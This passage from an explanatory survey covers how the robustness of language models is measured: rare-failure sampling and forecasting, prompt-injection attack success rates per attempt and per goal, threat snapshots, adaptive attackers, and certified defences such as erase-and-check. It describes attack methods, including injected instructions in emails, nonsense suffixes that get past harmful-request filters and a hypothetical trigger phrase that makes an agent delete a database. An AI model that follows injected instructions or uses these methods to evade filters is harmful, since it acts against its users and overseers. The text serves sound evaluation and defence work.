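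*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate rare failures without an altered model. The software starts many answers at once, pauses partway and uses the model's activations to group the unfinished answers by how risky they look. It then copies answers from small, risky groups and drops some from large, ordinary ones, adjusting the weights so that each group's total weight stays the same.

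For example, suppose 10 of 1,000 unfinished answers look risky, so their group has a total weight of 0.01. If the software replaces them with 500 copies, each copy has a weight of 0.00002. The model then continues the copies differently, and the final estimate is the total weight of the answers that turn out harmful. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average however the software groups the answers, but poor grouping can make it as imprecise as ordinary sampling. The tester can reuse the same answers after changing the definition of harm.

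### Reaching a rare failure in stages

A related approach, called splitting, breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. Suppose one prompt in ten produces an answer of more than 1,000 tokens, one in ten of those produces more than 2,000, and so on through five levels. The chance of reaching the last level is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. At each level, the tester keeps the prompts that reached it, makes small changes to them, and measures what share of the new prompts reach the next level.

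*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) used this method to estimate how often models produce extremely long or repetitive answers, with as few as 200 runs. The method only requires sending prompts and reading answers, so it works on commercial models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It creates prompts by converting random numbers into tokens with the help of another language model. These prompts may not resemble anything a user would type, and the estimates change considerably when a different model helps with the conversion. Eshra and colleagues therefore present the probabilities as a way to compare models under the same conditions, not as failure rates in actual use.

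Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, applied splitting to the activations of Wu and Hilton's small transformers. They also found that, in the earlier comparison, importance sampling often produced no examples of the rarest tokens and so gave an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton had corrected such estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a tester would not know in practice.

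In the new comparison, splitting usually beat Wu and Hilton's method of recombining activations when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, recombination did better because it tends to overestimate. A safety team that mainly fears missing a danger might therefore reasonably prefer recombination, even though it is usually less accurate. Parulekar and Liu do not offer either method as a guarantee. Their method assumes a particular shape for the distribution of activations, and some activations it explores may not correspond to any real text.

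Splitting also needs a score that rises as a failure gets closer, such as the length of an answer. If an agent behaves normally until one exact phrase makes it delete a database, no intermediate level leads towards the failure. Littlewood and Strigini described this kind of sudden failure in ordinary software.

### Forecasting a large deployment from a small test

The methods so far estimate the rate of a particular failure. A company about to release a model may instead want to know how bad the worst of a million requests will be, after testing only a thousand. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates this by extrapolating from the riskiest requests in the test.

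They first estimate each request's elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that the model responds to it with the unwanted behaviour. Even if no test answer is harmful, these probabilities show how close each request came. They convert each one to a score:

score = −ln(−ln p)

Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, predicts that for the top scores from many kinds of distribution, ln S falls in a straight line as the score rises, where S is the share of requests with a higher score. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the score at which S = 1/n, which is their forecast for the riskiest of n requests.

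On this line, every tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies ln p by the same factor. Suppose the top 1% of test requests have elicitation probabilities of at least one in a million, and the top 0.1% have at least one in 10,000. The power of ten has gone from −6 to −4, a factor of two-thirds, and the forecast continues in the same way:

| Number of requests | Highest elicitation probability | Basis |
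|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | test |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | test |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% | forecast |

A large deployment can be risky even if no single request is. If 100,000 requests each have a one-in-100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast how risky the worst of up to 90,000 requests would be. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more. Fitting a bell curve to all the scores, instead of a line to the top ten, gave an average error of a factor of about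 250. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key term. Their forecasts of the highest elicitation probability in this experiment were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average.

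Angell and colleagues estimate the probability of any harmful answer more efficiently. They used 30% of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the highest risk among the other 70%, with good results. This was a fairly easy test because the random split put versions of the same 309 requests in both groups. It shows that the method can predict the effect of new wordings, but it doesn't show how well the method would work on new topics.

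### When the tail is not smooth

Jones and colleagues assume that test requests and later requests come from the same distribution, so changes in use after release can invalidate a forecast. They checked forecasts over at most a thousandfold increase in the number of requests. Nobody has checked whether the line stays straight over a millionfold increase, such as from 1,000 test requests to a billion, though Jones and colleagues suggest that forecasting further should require only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic chart.

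A different kind of failure can make the forecast wrong much sooner. Suppose one request in 50,000 contains a phrase that always triggers a harmful answer. A test of 1,000 requests has a 98% chance of missing the phrase, and the ten highest scores are then unaffected by it. In the example above, the forecast for the highest probability of a harmful answer among 100,000 requests would be 1.7%. But there is an 86% chance that at least one of those requests contains the phrase, which makes the actual highest probability 100%.

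Wu and Hilton suggest defining an input distribution broad enough to give some probability to any input the model might receive after release, then estimating the chance that an input drawn from it leads to a catastrophic output. In principle, this distribution would include the trigger phrase, but the phrase might be so rare that no sampling method would find it. That would leave only methods based on activations, which researchers have so far tested on very small models. An attacker has an easier task, because they can reuse the phrase after finding it once.

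## How is robustness measured against a deliberate attacker?

Sampling methods measure failures on requests drawn from a distribution, but an attacker chooses which requests to send. Someone who knows a rare trigger phrase can use it in every request, even if the model rarely fails in ordinary use.

Agents also face prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email or a web page, to redirect its actions. The attacker does not need access to the agent. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026), which describes the model's tests, Anthropic points out that one email sent to a thousand inboxes can affect every agent that summarises it.

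A low average success rate for attacks can hide a weakness in one scenario. In a test of agents that operate a computer screen, from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), attacks succeeded in 0.54% of 2,800 attempts, or about 15. All the successes were in one of the 14 scenarios, where the success rate was therefore about 7.5%.

### Success per attempt and success per goal

Testers report attack success per attempt or per goal. The rate per attempt is the share of all attempts that succeed. The rate per goal is the share of attack goals, such as making an agent send out a private file, that the attacker achieves at least once within k attempts. This is pass@k with a successful attack counted as a pass. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the rate per goal is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With a 5% chance per attempt, an attacker succeeds within ten attempts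 40% of the time and within 100 attempts 99.4% of the time.

Attack success rates can't be compared unless the number of attempts is known. The security company Gray Swan built a prompt-injection benchmark with AI developers and government institutes. In the July results, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.0% of the time against Opus 5. A single attempt against Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, so comparing that rate with Opus 5's 15-attempt rate would show a gap of 1.1 percentage points instead of 18.

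A safeguard can lower an attacker's success rate per attempt without changing the share of scenarios in which the attacker succeeds at least once. In one of the September coding tests, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. Filters that check incoming material before the model acts on it reduced the success rate per attempt against Opus 5 from 91% to 18%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios. At 18%, an attacker needs five or six attempts on average to succeed. The filters help a lot if somebody notices the failed attempts and blocks the attacker, but not much if the attacker can keep trying.

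The formula also assumes that p stays the same across attempts. This is reasonable if the attacker repeats one attack and relies on the randomness of the model's answers, but p can rise if the attacker learns from each failure.

### Why the curve flattens

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's results for a model from late 2025 at 1, 10 and 100 attempts. The last column shows what would have happened if every goal had been equally hard:

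| Attempts | Claude Opus 4.5 | If all goals were equally hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

As with retries on ordinary tasks, the easy goals fall early and later attempts go to harder ones. The overall rate is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^k over the goals, so three sets of goals can all have a 5% success rate per attempt and still give very different results:

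| Goals | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every goal has p = 5% | 5% | 40% | 99% |
| 10% of goals have p = 30%, 40% have p = 5%, the rest are impossible | 5% | 26% | 50% |
| 10% of goals have p = 50%, the rest are impossible | 5% | 10% | 10% |

Anthropic's 2026 cards for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 give results for up to 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. These are the September figures:

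| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

These curves are still fairly close to straight lines. When p is small, 1 − (1 − p)^k is approximately k × p, so the rate grows in proportion to the number of attempts until the attacker is nearly certain to achieve the easiest goals. GPT-5.6 Sol had already passed that point in July. Its rate rose from 3.1% to 20.0% over 15 attempts, but would have reached 38% if all the goals had been equally hard.

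Attack success rates for a few attempts put only loose limits on the rate for 100. Fable 5.1 followed the injected instructions in five of 7,124 runs, or 0.07%. If attempts are independent, its rate for 100 attempts is between 1.0%, the rate measured for 15 attempts, and about 7%, the rate if all goals are equally hard. Five successes are too few for a precise estimate, so the upper limit could be about twice as high.

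The number of goals tested also limits precision. VentureBeat reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, when it operated a computer screen without safeguards, succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. The 78.6% figure matches 11 successes in 14 scenarios, and Anthropic's later tests of this kind used 14 scenarios. If this test also used 14, the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 52% to 92%, and more attempts per scenario would not narrow it much. In a coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts.

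### When the curve becomes a power law

Schaeffer and colleagues studied how the chance of failure changes as the number of attempts grows in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025). For a single goal, if each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially as k increases. Averaged over many goals, however, the chance of failure often follows a power law, in which every tenfold increase in attempts divides it by the same factor.

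The difference comes from the hardest goals. After k attempts, the goals that remain are mostly those with p below roughly 1/k, so the shape of the curve depends on how many goals have a very small p. If the density of goals near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b − 1), then for large k:

share of goals not yet achieved ≈ C × k^(−b)

Here C is a constant. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, then b = 1 and the exact share of goals remaining after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), which is 10% after nine attempts and 1% after 99. If very hard goals are more common and b is 0.5, cutting the remaining share to a tenth takes 100 times as many attempts.

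There is no power law if even the hardest goals have a substantial chance p of success on each attempt. If p is at least 1% for every goal, fewer than 1% of goals remain unachieved after 500 attempts, and that share keeps falling exponentially. If some goals are impossible, that share levels off instead.

For Opus 4.5, the share of goals that attackers failed to achieve fell from 66% after ten attempts to 37% after 100. After 1,000 attempts, it would be about 21% if the decline from there followed a power law, but still 37% if the remaining goals were impossible. Results for only three numbers of attempts are not enough to tell which is right.

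### Threat snapshots

Testing a whole agent is slow, and a failure may come from the model or from the software around it. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) isolates the model's part with "threat snapshots". A snapshot records everything the model receives at one step of an agent's run. It also specifies where the attacker can insert text, what the attacker wants, and how to score the model's response from 0 to 1. In one example, a coding assistant reads a file that the attacker controls, and the attacker wants the assistant to add a malicious package to a program.

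Because the software sends the model all the relevant text at every step, a tester can reproduce the dangerous moment without running the steps before it.

Bazinska and colleagues built snapshots for ten applications, each with three levels of defence: a basic system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), a stronger prompt with more harmless material around the attack, and the basic prompt plus a check by a second call to the same model. They then turned the snapshots into an online game in which 947 players wrote 194,331 different attacks against seven models. Of these attacks, 10,935 (5.6%) succeeded.

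The researchers reran the successful attacks on all seven models and kept the 210 that worked best on average. They then tested 31 models on these attacks, running each combination of attack and snapshot five times. With 21 attacks per application and 30 snapshots, this gave 3,150 scored responses per model. A model's vulnerability score is the average score of these responses, and lower is better. Grok 4, Grok 4 Fast and Claude Opus 4.1 had the lowest scores, all with reasoning turned on.

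This score gives partial credit and averages over attacks, so it is not the chance that an attacker succeeds within k attempts. An attacker would use the best attack, not an average one. Suppose one of 21 attacks always works on model A and the others never do, while every attack works on model B 20% of the time. A scores about 0.05 and B scores 0.20, which makes A look safer, but an attacker who knows the best attack succeeds every time against A and only 20% of the time against B.

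The published confidence intervals come from resampling repeated responses to the same attacks, so they cover the randomness of the model's answers but not the choice of attacks or applications. They therefore apply to results on the benchmark and not to results on new attacks. The choice of attacks may also favour some models. All 210 attacks had worked on models used in the game, some of which were also in the ranking. Bazinska and colleagues found that the ranking changed little when they selected attacks differently, though attack quality had the largest effect. Gray Swan also collects attacks for its own benchmark in competitions, and Anthropic leaves out the models targeted in those competitions because these models usually do worse.

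A snapshot also cannot show how likely the agent is to read the attacker's text, because that depends on the rest of the system.

### Do larger models and longer reasoning help?

Bazinska and colleagues compared models of different sizes within five families and found that, without reasoning, the larger ones were no more secure and occasionally less so, even though larger models do better on most tests. With reasoning, larger models were modestly more secure, mostly between the smallest models and the next size up. Reasoning made most models more secure, but it made two of the smallest, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5 nano, less secure.

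Results from 2026 are also mixed, though they compare models by capability because developers rarely publish sizes. In the July results, Sol, the most capable of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, was also the most robust. The attacker succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time against Sol, 30.4% against Terra and 43.9% against Luna. Anthropic's July browser test gave the opposite result for two of its models. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded in 0.93% of attempts against Claude Sonnet 5 and 29.7% against the more capable Mythos 5.

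Robustness can improve greatly from one version of a model to the next. In the same browser test, the attack success rate fell from 31.5% for Opus 4.8 to 3.7% for Opus 5. This suggests that training matters more than size, but the models differ in too many ways for these comparisons to prove it.

Extra reasoning usually helps a model resist attacks, but not always. In July, it reduced the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.8 from 17.4% to 7.0% in the coding test, but in the browser test the rate was 17.8% without reasoning and 31.5% with it. Some older comparisons are unusable because Gray Swan later found that reasoning had been on in runs of newer Claude models labelled as having it off. In the corrected September results for computer use, reasoning lowered the rate for Sonnet 5 from 4.9% to 2.3%.

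### Why fixed attacks make defences look too strong

A test with a fixed set of attacks can only underestimate what the best attack would achieve:

highest success rate among tested attacks ≤ highest success rate among all possible attacks

A high rate therefore proves that a weakness exists, but a low rate may just mean that the test did not include the right attack. In the July browser test, no attack got past Anthropic's strongest safeguards on Opus 5 in any of 129 scenarios. If these were a random sample, the rule of three implies with 95% confidence that at most about 2.3% of similar scenarios are vulnerable. But this limit applies only to attacks like those in the test, and a real attacker can write a different one.

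Measured robustness depends heavily on the quality of the attacks. In Bazinska and colleagues' data, the publicly released attacks had an average score of 0.18, while the 210 used for the benchmark averaged 0.56. The researchers withheld the best attacks partly so that developers could not tune their models to them.

New attacks can also change the result for a model that has already been tested. In July, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark. By September, Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and the rate was 4.8%. Anthropic had also started running the test with its standard blocking filters on, so the new attacks may not explain the whole increase.

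The September card shows an even larger effect. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, learns from practice on the test scenarios. Anthropic reported results for the usual version and for a stronger one that had trained for longer on more varied attacks. Each made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios, against models with reasoning on and no injection filters:

| Model | Usual attacker: attempts that succeed | Scenarios broken | Stronger attacker: attempts that succeed | Scenarios broken |
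|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 31 | 56.9% | 38 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 27 | 90.9% | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 | 19.5% | 36 |

Opus 5 looks more robust than Fable 5.1 against the usual attacker but less robust against the stronger one, so even the ranking of models can depend on the attacker.

The figures for Fable 5.1 mostly describe the older Opus 4.8, because Anthropic's system passes a request to that model when a filter detects a possible cybersecurity risk. Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1 in the test with the usual attacker, and about 64% in the test with the stronger attacker. All the successful attacks in the second test were on Opus 4.8, where nearly nine in ten attacks worked. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. That is encouraging, but the filter had already removed the requests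 that looked most suspicious, so the remaining attacks may have been weaker.

Anthropic describes these tests as deliberately generous to the attacker, because a real attacker usually can't practise on the exact scenario, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. But Gray Swan trained the usual version of Shade on earlier Claude models and did not adapt it to the models in the table, so an attacker who practised on the current model might do better. The rates are useful for finding weaknesses, but a real attacker's success rate could be higher or lower.

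Nasr and colleagues (2025) found that attackers who adapt to a defence can usually get past it, even if it stops nearly all known attacks.

*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains why finding the worst case is so difficult for language models. In older research on image recognition, the attacker could change each pixel only slightly, such as by at most 8/255 of its range, and a program could calculate which small changes did the most damage. Researchers usually let attackers give a language model any text, so the search has no natural limit. Text also changes in whole tokens, which makes this kind of calculation much less effective. When Rando and colleagues wrote, people still found stronger attacks than automated methods did.

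Scoring is another source of error. Testers often use a language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and an attack that fools the tested model may also fool the judge. If a defence uses the same judge to block answers, it gets a perfect score because it blocks exactly what the test would count as a failure. Many agent tests can avoid using a language model as the judge. In Anthropic's browser test, for example, a program checks whether the agent carried out the injected instruction.

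A defence can also reduce the attack success rate to zero by refusing every request, so the rate is informative only alongside the success rate on ordinary tasks. Bazinska and colleagues did not measure success on ordinary tasks.

Rando and colleagues think demonstrating attacks on real systems is still worthwhile when the harm is clear. For scientific progress, they recommend studying narrower problems with a precisely defined attacker and goal, such as image attacks with a set limit on pixel changes. They warn that even these problems may be hard to solve, since image recognition is still vulnerable to small pixel changes after a decade of research.

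## Can robustness be proved?

Testing can show only that the attacks tried so far have failed. A proof could rule out a whole class of attacks, including ones nobody has thought of yet. Researchers call a proved bound of this kind a certificate, and it has three parts:

- the property, such as "the filter flags this request as harmful"
- the inputs, which can be every input in a set or an average over a distribution
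- the confidence, which is below 100% if the proof relies on random samples.

### Adding noise to an image

The best-known certificates come from a method in image recognition called randomised smoothing. It makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to every pixel, has a classifier label each copy and returns the most common label. An attacker who changes the image slightly also shifts the noisy copies slightly, so most of them keep the same label.

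Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how large a change this method can withstand. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p_A the probability of the most common label and p_B the probability of the runner-up. The result stays the same for every change smaller than:

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, where pixel values range from 0 to 1. If σ is 0.5, p_A is 90% and p_B is 10%, then R is 0.25 × 2.56, or 0.64. An attacker could make a change of that size by changing one pixel by 64% of its range or 100 pixels by 6.4% each.

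The proof shows that, given these probabilities, the classifier that is easiest to fool has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. Before the attack, 90% of the noisy copies lie on the correct side of this boundary. A change of 0.5 lowers that to 61%, and a change of 0.64 lowers it to 50%, so the correct answer no longer has a majority. Any other classifier with the same probabilities does at least as well.

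Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies per image and used a binomial lower bound with 99.9% confidence. They tested the method on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs:

| Size of change | Correct and certified | Correct with no attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

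Stronger noise protects against larger changes but makes the photographs harder to recognise.

### Why text is harder

Text can't be changed by a little noise, because every edit inserts, removes or replaces at least one whole token. The number of edits is also a poor measure of how much a text's meaning has changed, since removing "not" from "do not delete the files" reverses the instruction, while a complete rewrite can leave the meaning unchanged. Written answers are also harder to count as votes than image labels, because two answers rarely match word for word.

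Researchers usually get around this by certifying a yes-or-no verdict, such as whether a request is harmful, against a limited number of edits. One way is to delete tokens at random. Suppose the software keeps 20 random tokens of a 100-token prompt, repeats this many times and takes the majority verdict. If an attacker has replaced three tokens, the share of copies that contain none of them is:

(80 × 79 × 78) / (100 × 99 × 98) = 51%

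The unaffected copies are the same as copies of the original prompt, so the attacker can affect at most 49% of the verdicts. If more than 99.2% of the original copies count as harmful, the attacker can't change the majority verdict. With four replaced tokens, only 40% of copies are unaffected and the guarantee no longer holds.

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, use random deletion with Llama-3, which they train to handle the gaps this leaves. In tests, the success rate of one known type of automated attack fell from 84.2% to 1.2%. The certificate also covers unknown attacks, but only up to its limit on edits.

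Certificates based on sampling can require a lot of computation. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) used a million samples for each harmful prompt, and its full set of experiments, with 50 prompts per configuration, took about two weeks on eight high-end processors. The 99% confidence applies to each prompt separately, so across 50 prompts the chance of at least one false certificate could be about 39% if the errors are independent.

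Some guarantees also depend on assumptions about the attack. A defence called SmoothLLM randomly alters characters in copies of a prompt and combines the model's responses. Its guarantee assumes that an attack always fails once a certain number of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that success rates fall gradually, and proposed the weaker assumption that an attack with that many changes fails with at least a stated probability. This fits the data better, but an attacker can still look for a wording that works despite the changes.

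### Erase-and-check

A simpler certificate applies to filters that screen prompts for harmful requests. Attackers can often get a harmful request past such a filter by adding a string of nonsense. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) proposed "erase-and-check", which undoes the addition by brute force. To protect against up to d extra tokens at the end of a prompt, it removes the last token, then the last two, and so on up to d. It then runs the filter on the full prompt and every shortened version, and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them.

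The proof takes one line. If the attacker added d tokens or fewer, one of the shortened versions is the original request, so the system rejects the attacked prompt whenever the filter would have flagged the original. Over any collection of harmful requests:

detection rate under attack ≥ filter's detection rate without an attack

This holds for every possible string of up to d tokens, and establishing it doesn't require running an attack. But the guarantee depends on the filter's accuracy. With the language model Llama 2 as the filter, the certified detection rate was 92%, because Llama 2 missed 8% of the harmful requests even without an attack. DistilBERT, a small classifier trained for the job, caught all 120 test requests. By the rule of three, that is consistent with missing up to about 2.5% of similar requests. The guarantee doesn't cover attackers who reword the request instead of adding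 to it.

The cost depends on where the attacker can put the extra tokens. For a prompt that is 100 tokens long including the attack, protection against 20 extra tokens requires:

| Position of the extra tokens | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 1,811 |
| Scattered anywhere | about 7 × 10²⁰ |

For scattered tokens, DistilBERT took 0.3 seconds per prompt to protect against two tokens and 28 seconds to protect against six.

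Every extra check is also another chance to reject a harmless prompt. If each check had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, 21 checks would reject 2% of harmless prompts and 1,811 checks would reject 84%. In practice, many of the false alarms fall on the same prompts. DistilBERT, whose training data included shortened harmless prompts, still accepted about 98% of harmless prompts when the attacker could insert a block of up to 30 tokens anywhere.

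### Certificates over a distribution of prompts

Another kind of certificate bounds average performance rather than the worst case. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a programming language for describing distributions of prompts. A Lumos program draws independent prompts, checks the model's response to each one and calculates a Clopper-Pearson confidence interval for the success rate. The method treats the model as a black box, so it works for models of any size.

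In one test, the image-reading model Qwen2-VL-7B had to say whether a right turn was possible in 200 simulated road scenes in heavy rain. The turn was possible in every scene, but the model got only 6% right (95% interval 3–10%). In clear weather, the interval was 78–88%. Chaudhary and colleagues describe the result in the rain as a critical safety failure, but advising against a possible turn is an overcautious mistake. Another model, Llava-1.5-7B, made more worrying mistakes in clear weather. Its interval for correctly judging whether the car had to stop was 19–30%, and in one scene it recommended driving on towards a barrier.

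Results from 2025 and 2026 mostly certify weaknesses. In *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?*, Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026) built conversations by moving between related harmful questions. For the worst of the leading models they tested, the certified lower bound on the chance of a catastrophic answer reached 70%.

Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh (2025), in *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection*, tested whether agents choose a suitable tool when other people can add misleading ones to the list. For four open-weight models with 4 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), the upper bound on the success rate was about 20% in the two hardest tests. To succeed, an agent had to choose correctly in all ten rounds, so an agent with an independent 85% chance in each round would also succeed about 20% of the time. A language model generated the misleading tools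 based on the agent's previous choice, so the test was severe and did not sample ordinary tool lists.

These certificates don't cover prompts outside the chosen distribution. Suppose a model passes 1,000 random prompts from a set of templates, so that its failure rate on the set is below 0.3% with 95% confidence. It could still fail every time on a prompt in another language. Even within the set, it could always fail on a rare prompt, and one such prompt is enough for an attacker.

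### Bounding every possible answer

The distribution certificates above are based on one sampled response per prompt or conversation. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) instead bounds the probability that a model's answer to a given prompt is acceptable, accounting for every answer the model could give. The software explores possible answers token by token, starting with the most probable, and a fixed program checks each complete answer. If the acceptable answers found so far have a total probability of 70% and the unacceptable ones 20%, the other 10% is undecided, so the chance of an acceptable answer is between 70% and 80%. The bound for that prompt needs no confidence level because the method uses no random sampling.

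Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt risky if the chance of an acceptable answer is below 90%. They drew 300 prompts for each of three tasks, adding instructions designed to provoke bad behaviour, and tested five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. With 95% confidence, the share of such prompts that are risky is at least:

| Task | Lowest bound among the models | Highest bound |
|---|---|---|
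| Not revealing private email addresses | 42% | not reported separately |
| Not writing insecure code | 27% | 46% |
| Not writing toxic text | 14% | 90% |

Counting every possible answer can give a very different result from sampling. When Chaudhary and colleagues sampled one answer per prompt in a similar privacy test, they estimated a 94–99% chance that Qwen3-4B would keep an address private. With BEAVER, the average bounds were 52–76%. The sampled answers came from the model's default settings, while BEAVER covers everything the model could generate from its raw probabilities. The sampled estimates are more relevant to someone using the default settings, and BEAVER's bounds are more relevant to an attacker who controls the settings.

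Sampling can similarly miss harmful outputs from models that rarely misbehave. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that sampling usually gives a lower bound of zero on such a model's chance of producing a harmful output, and gets a higher bound by steering the search towards harmful text. Such a bound can prove that a model is unsafe but never that it is safe. BEAVER can do both, but only for short answers. The limit was 16 tokens in the privacy test and 32 in the others, because the number of possible answers grows exponentially with length. With ten plausible choices for each token, there are 10³² answers of 32 tokens.

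### Checking the network itself

BEAVER runs the model on one prompt at a time. In neural-network verification, researchers analyse the network's calculations to try to prove something about all the inputs in a set at once, such as every image within a certain distance of a photograph.

Exact methods turn the network into a system of equations and inequalities and search for an input that breaks the rule. They either find one or prove that none exists. According to Cohen and colleagues, by 2019 these methods had handled networks of up to about 100,000 activations, and only when training had made the networks easier to verify but less capable.

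Conservative methods go further by tracking a range of possible values through each layer. They never approve an unsafe network, but they may fail to approve a safe one. Suppose a network subtracts a number from itself, and the number can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. The result is always 0, but a method that treats the two copies separately gets a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Over many layers, this extra width can build up until the range is too wide to prove anything.

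Chaudhary and colleagues consider this kind of analysis unworkable for today's language models because it scales badly, loses too much precision and needs access to the weights. Wadhwa and colleagues add that existing verifiers are designed for systems that give one fixed output for each input, while a language model samples its tokens at random and uses each one as input for the next.

Even with unlimited computing power, someone would still have to define precisely the property to be proved. "The output never contains this password" is easy to state precisely, but "the output is never harmful" is not. Rando and colleagues see little hope of principled defences for language models while the goal has no formal definition and the attacker has no clear limits. BEAVER's guarantees depend on the program that checks the answers. In the privacy test, that program looked for any of 3,294 known email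 addresses, so an answer that spelled out an address in words could pass. In the toxicity test, a classifier scored the text, so any mistakes it made carry over into the proof.

### Can a long enough prompt bring out any behaviour?

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that, under certain assumptions, some prompt will bring out any kind of bad behaviour that training makes very unlikely but does not remove.

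The theorem treats the model as a mixture of a badly behaved part, with a small weight α, and a well-behaved part, with weight 1 − α. A prompt works like evidence about which part is writing. Each sentence typical of the bad part shifts the weights towards it, and enough of them make the whole model behave that way. The required length, in sentences, is:

(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

β measures how strongly an average sentence from the bad part gives it away, and ε is how close the model's behaviour has to come to the bad part's, on a scale from −1 to 1. Wolf and colleagues estimated β at between 5 and 20 for Llama models. With α at one in a billion, β at 5 and ε at 0.01, the formula gives 5.3, so six sentences are enough. Reducing α to one in a billion billion raises this only to ten. Generating 1,000 answers and keeping the best-behaved one adds between one and two sentences.

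Wolf and colleagues illustrated the effect with Llama 2 13B, using prompts from a copy they had trained to be disagreeable. The original model started to behave like the copy after about three sentences. The copy is only a stand-in for the bad part, which nobody knows how to extract.

The theorem assumes more than a non-zero probability of bad behaviour. The bad part of the model must keep behaving badly after any prompt, and its sentences must remain distinguishable from those of the good part. A model that very occasionally picks an unlucky token can write something harmful without containing a part that does so consistently. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that every rare failure can be triggered on demand.

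It also applies to a model with fixed weights that an attacker can influence only through the prompt. A complete system can have other safeguards. Wolf and colleagues accept that limiting prompt length could help in theory, although a limit of five sentences would make most products useless. An output filter is more practical. A system that chooses the best of 1,000 answers must return one of them even if all are bad, but a filter can return nothing. If it blocks every message containing a card number, no prompt can make the system send one in a form that the filter recognises.

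When harms are less clear-cut, a filter can be wrong, and it matters how often. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) bounds the error rate of a language model that judges whether responses are safe. The bound holds only if later prompts and responses come from the same distribution as those used for certification, so it does not cover an attacker who invents a new kind of prompt. An outside filter also protects only a system that its operator controls. Wadhwa and colleagues point out that anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can remove the filter.

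## Do test results hold after deployment?

A test score describes a system on the day it was tested. Using the score to predict performance after deployment assumes that the tasks, the grading and the system stay the same, and that the model behaves in use as it did in the test.

### A different mix of tasks

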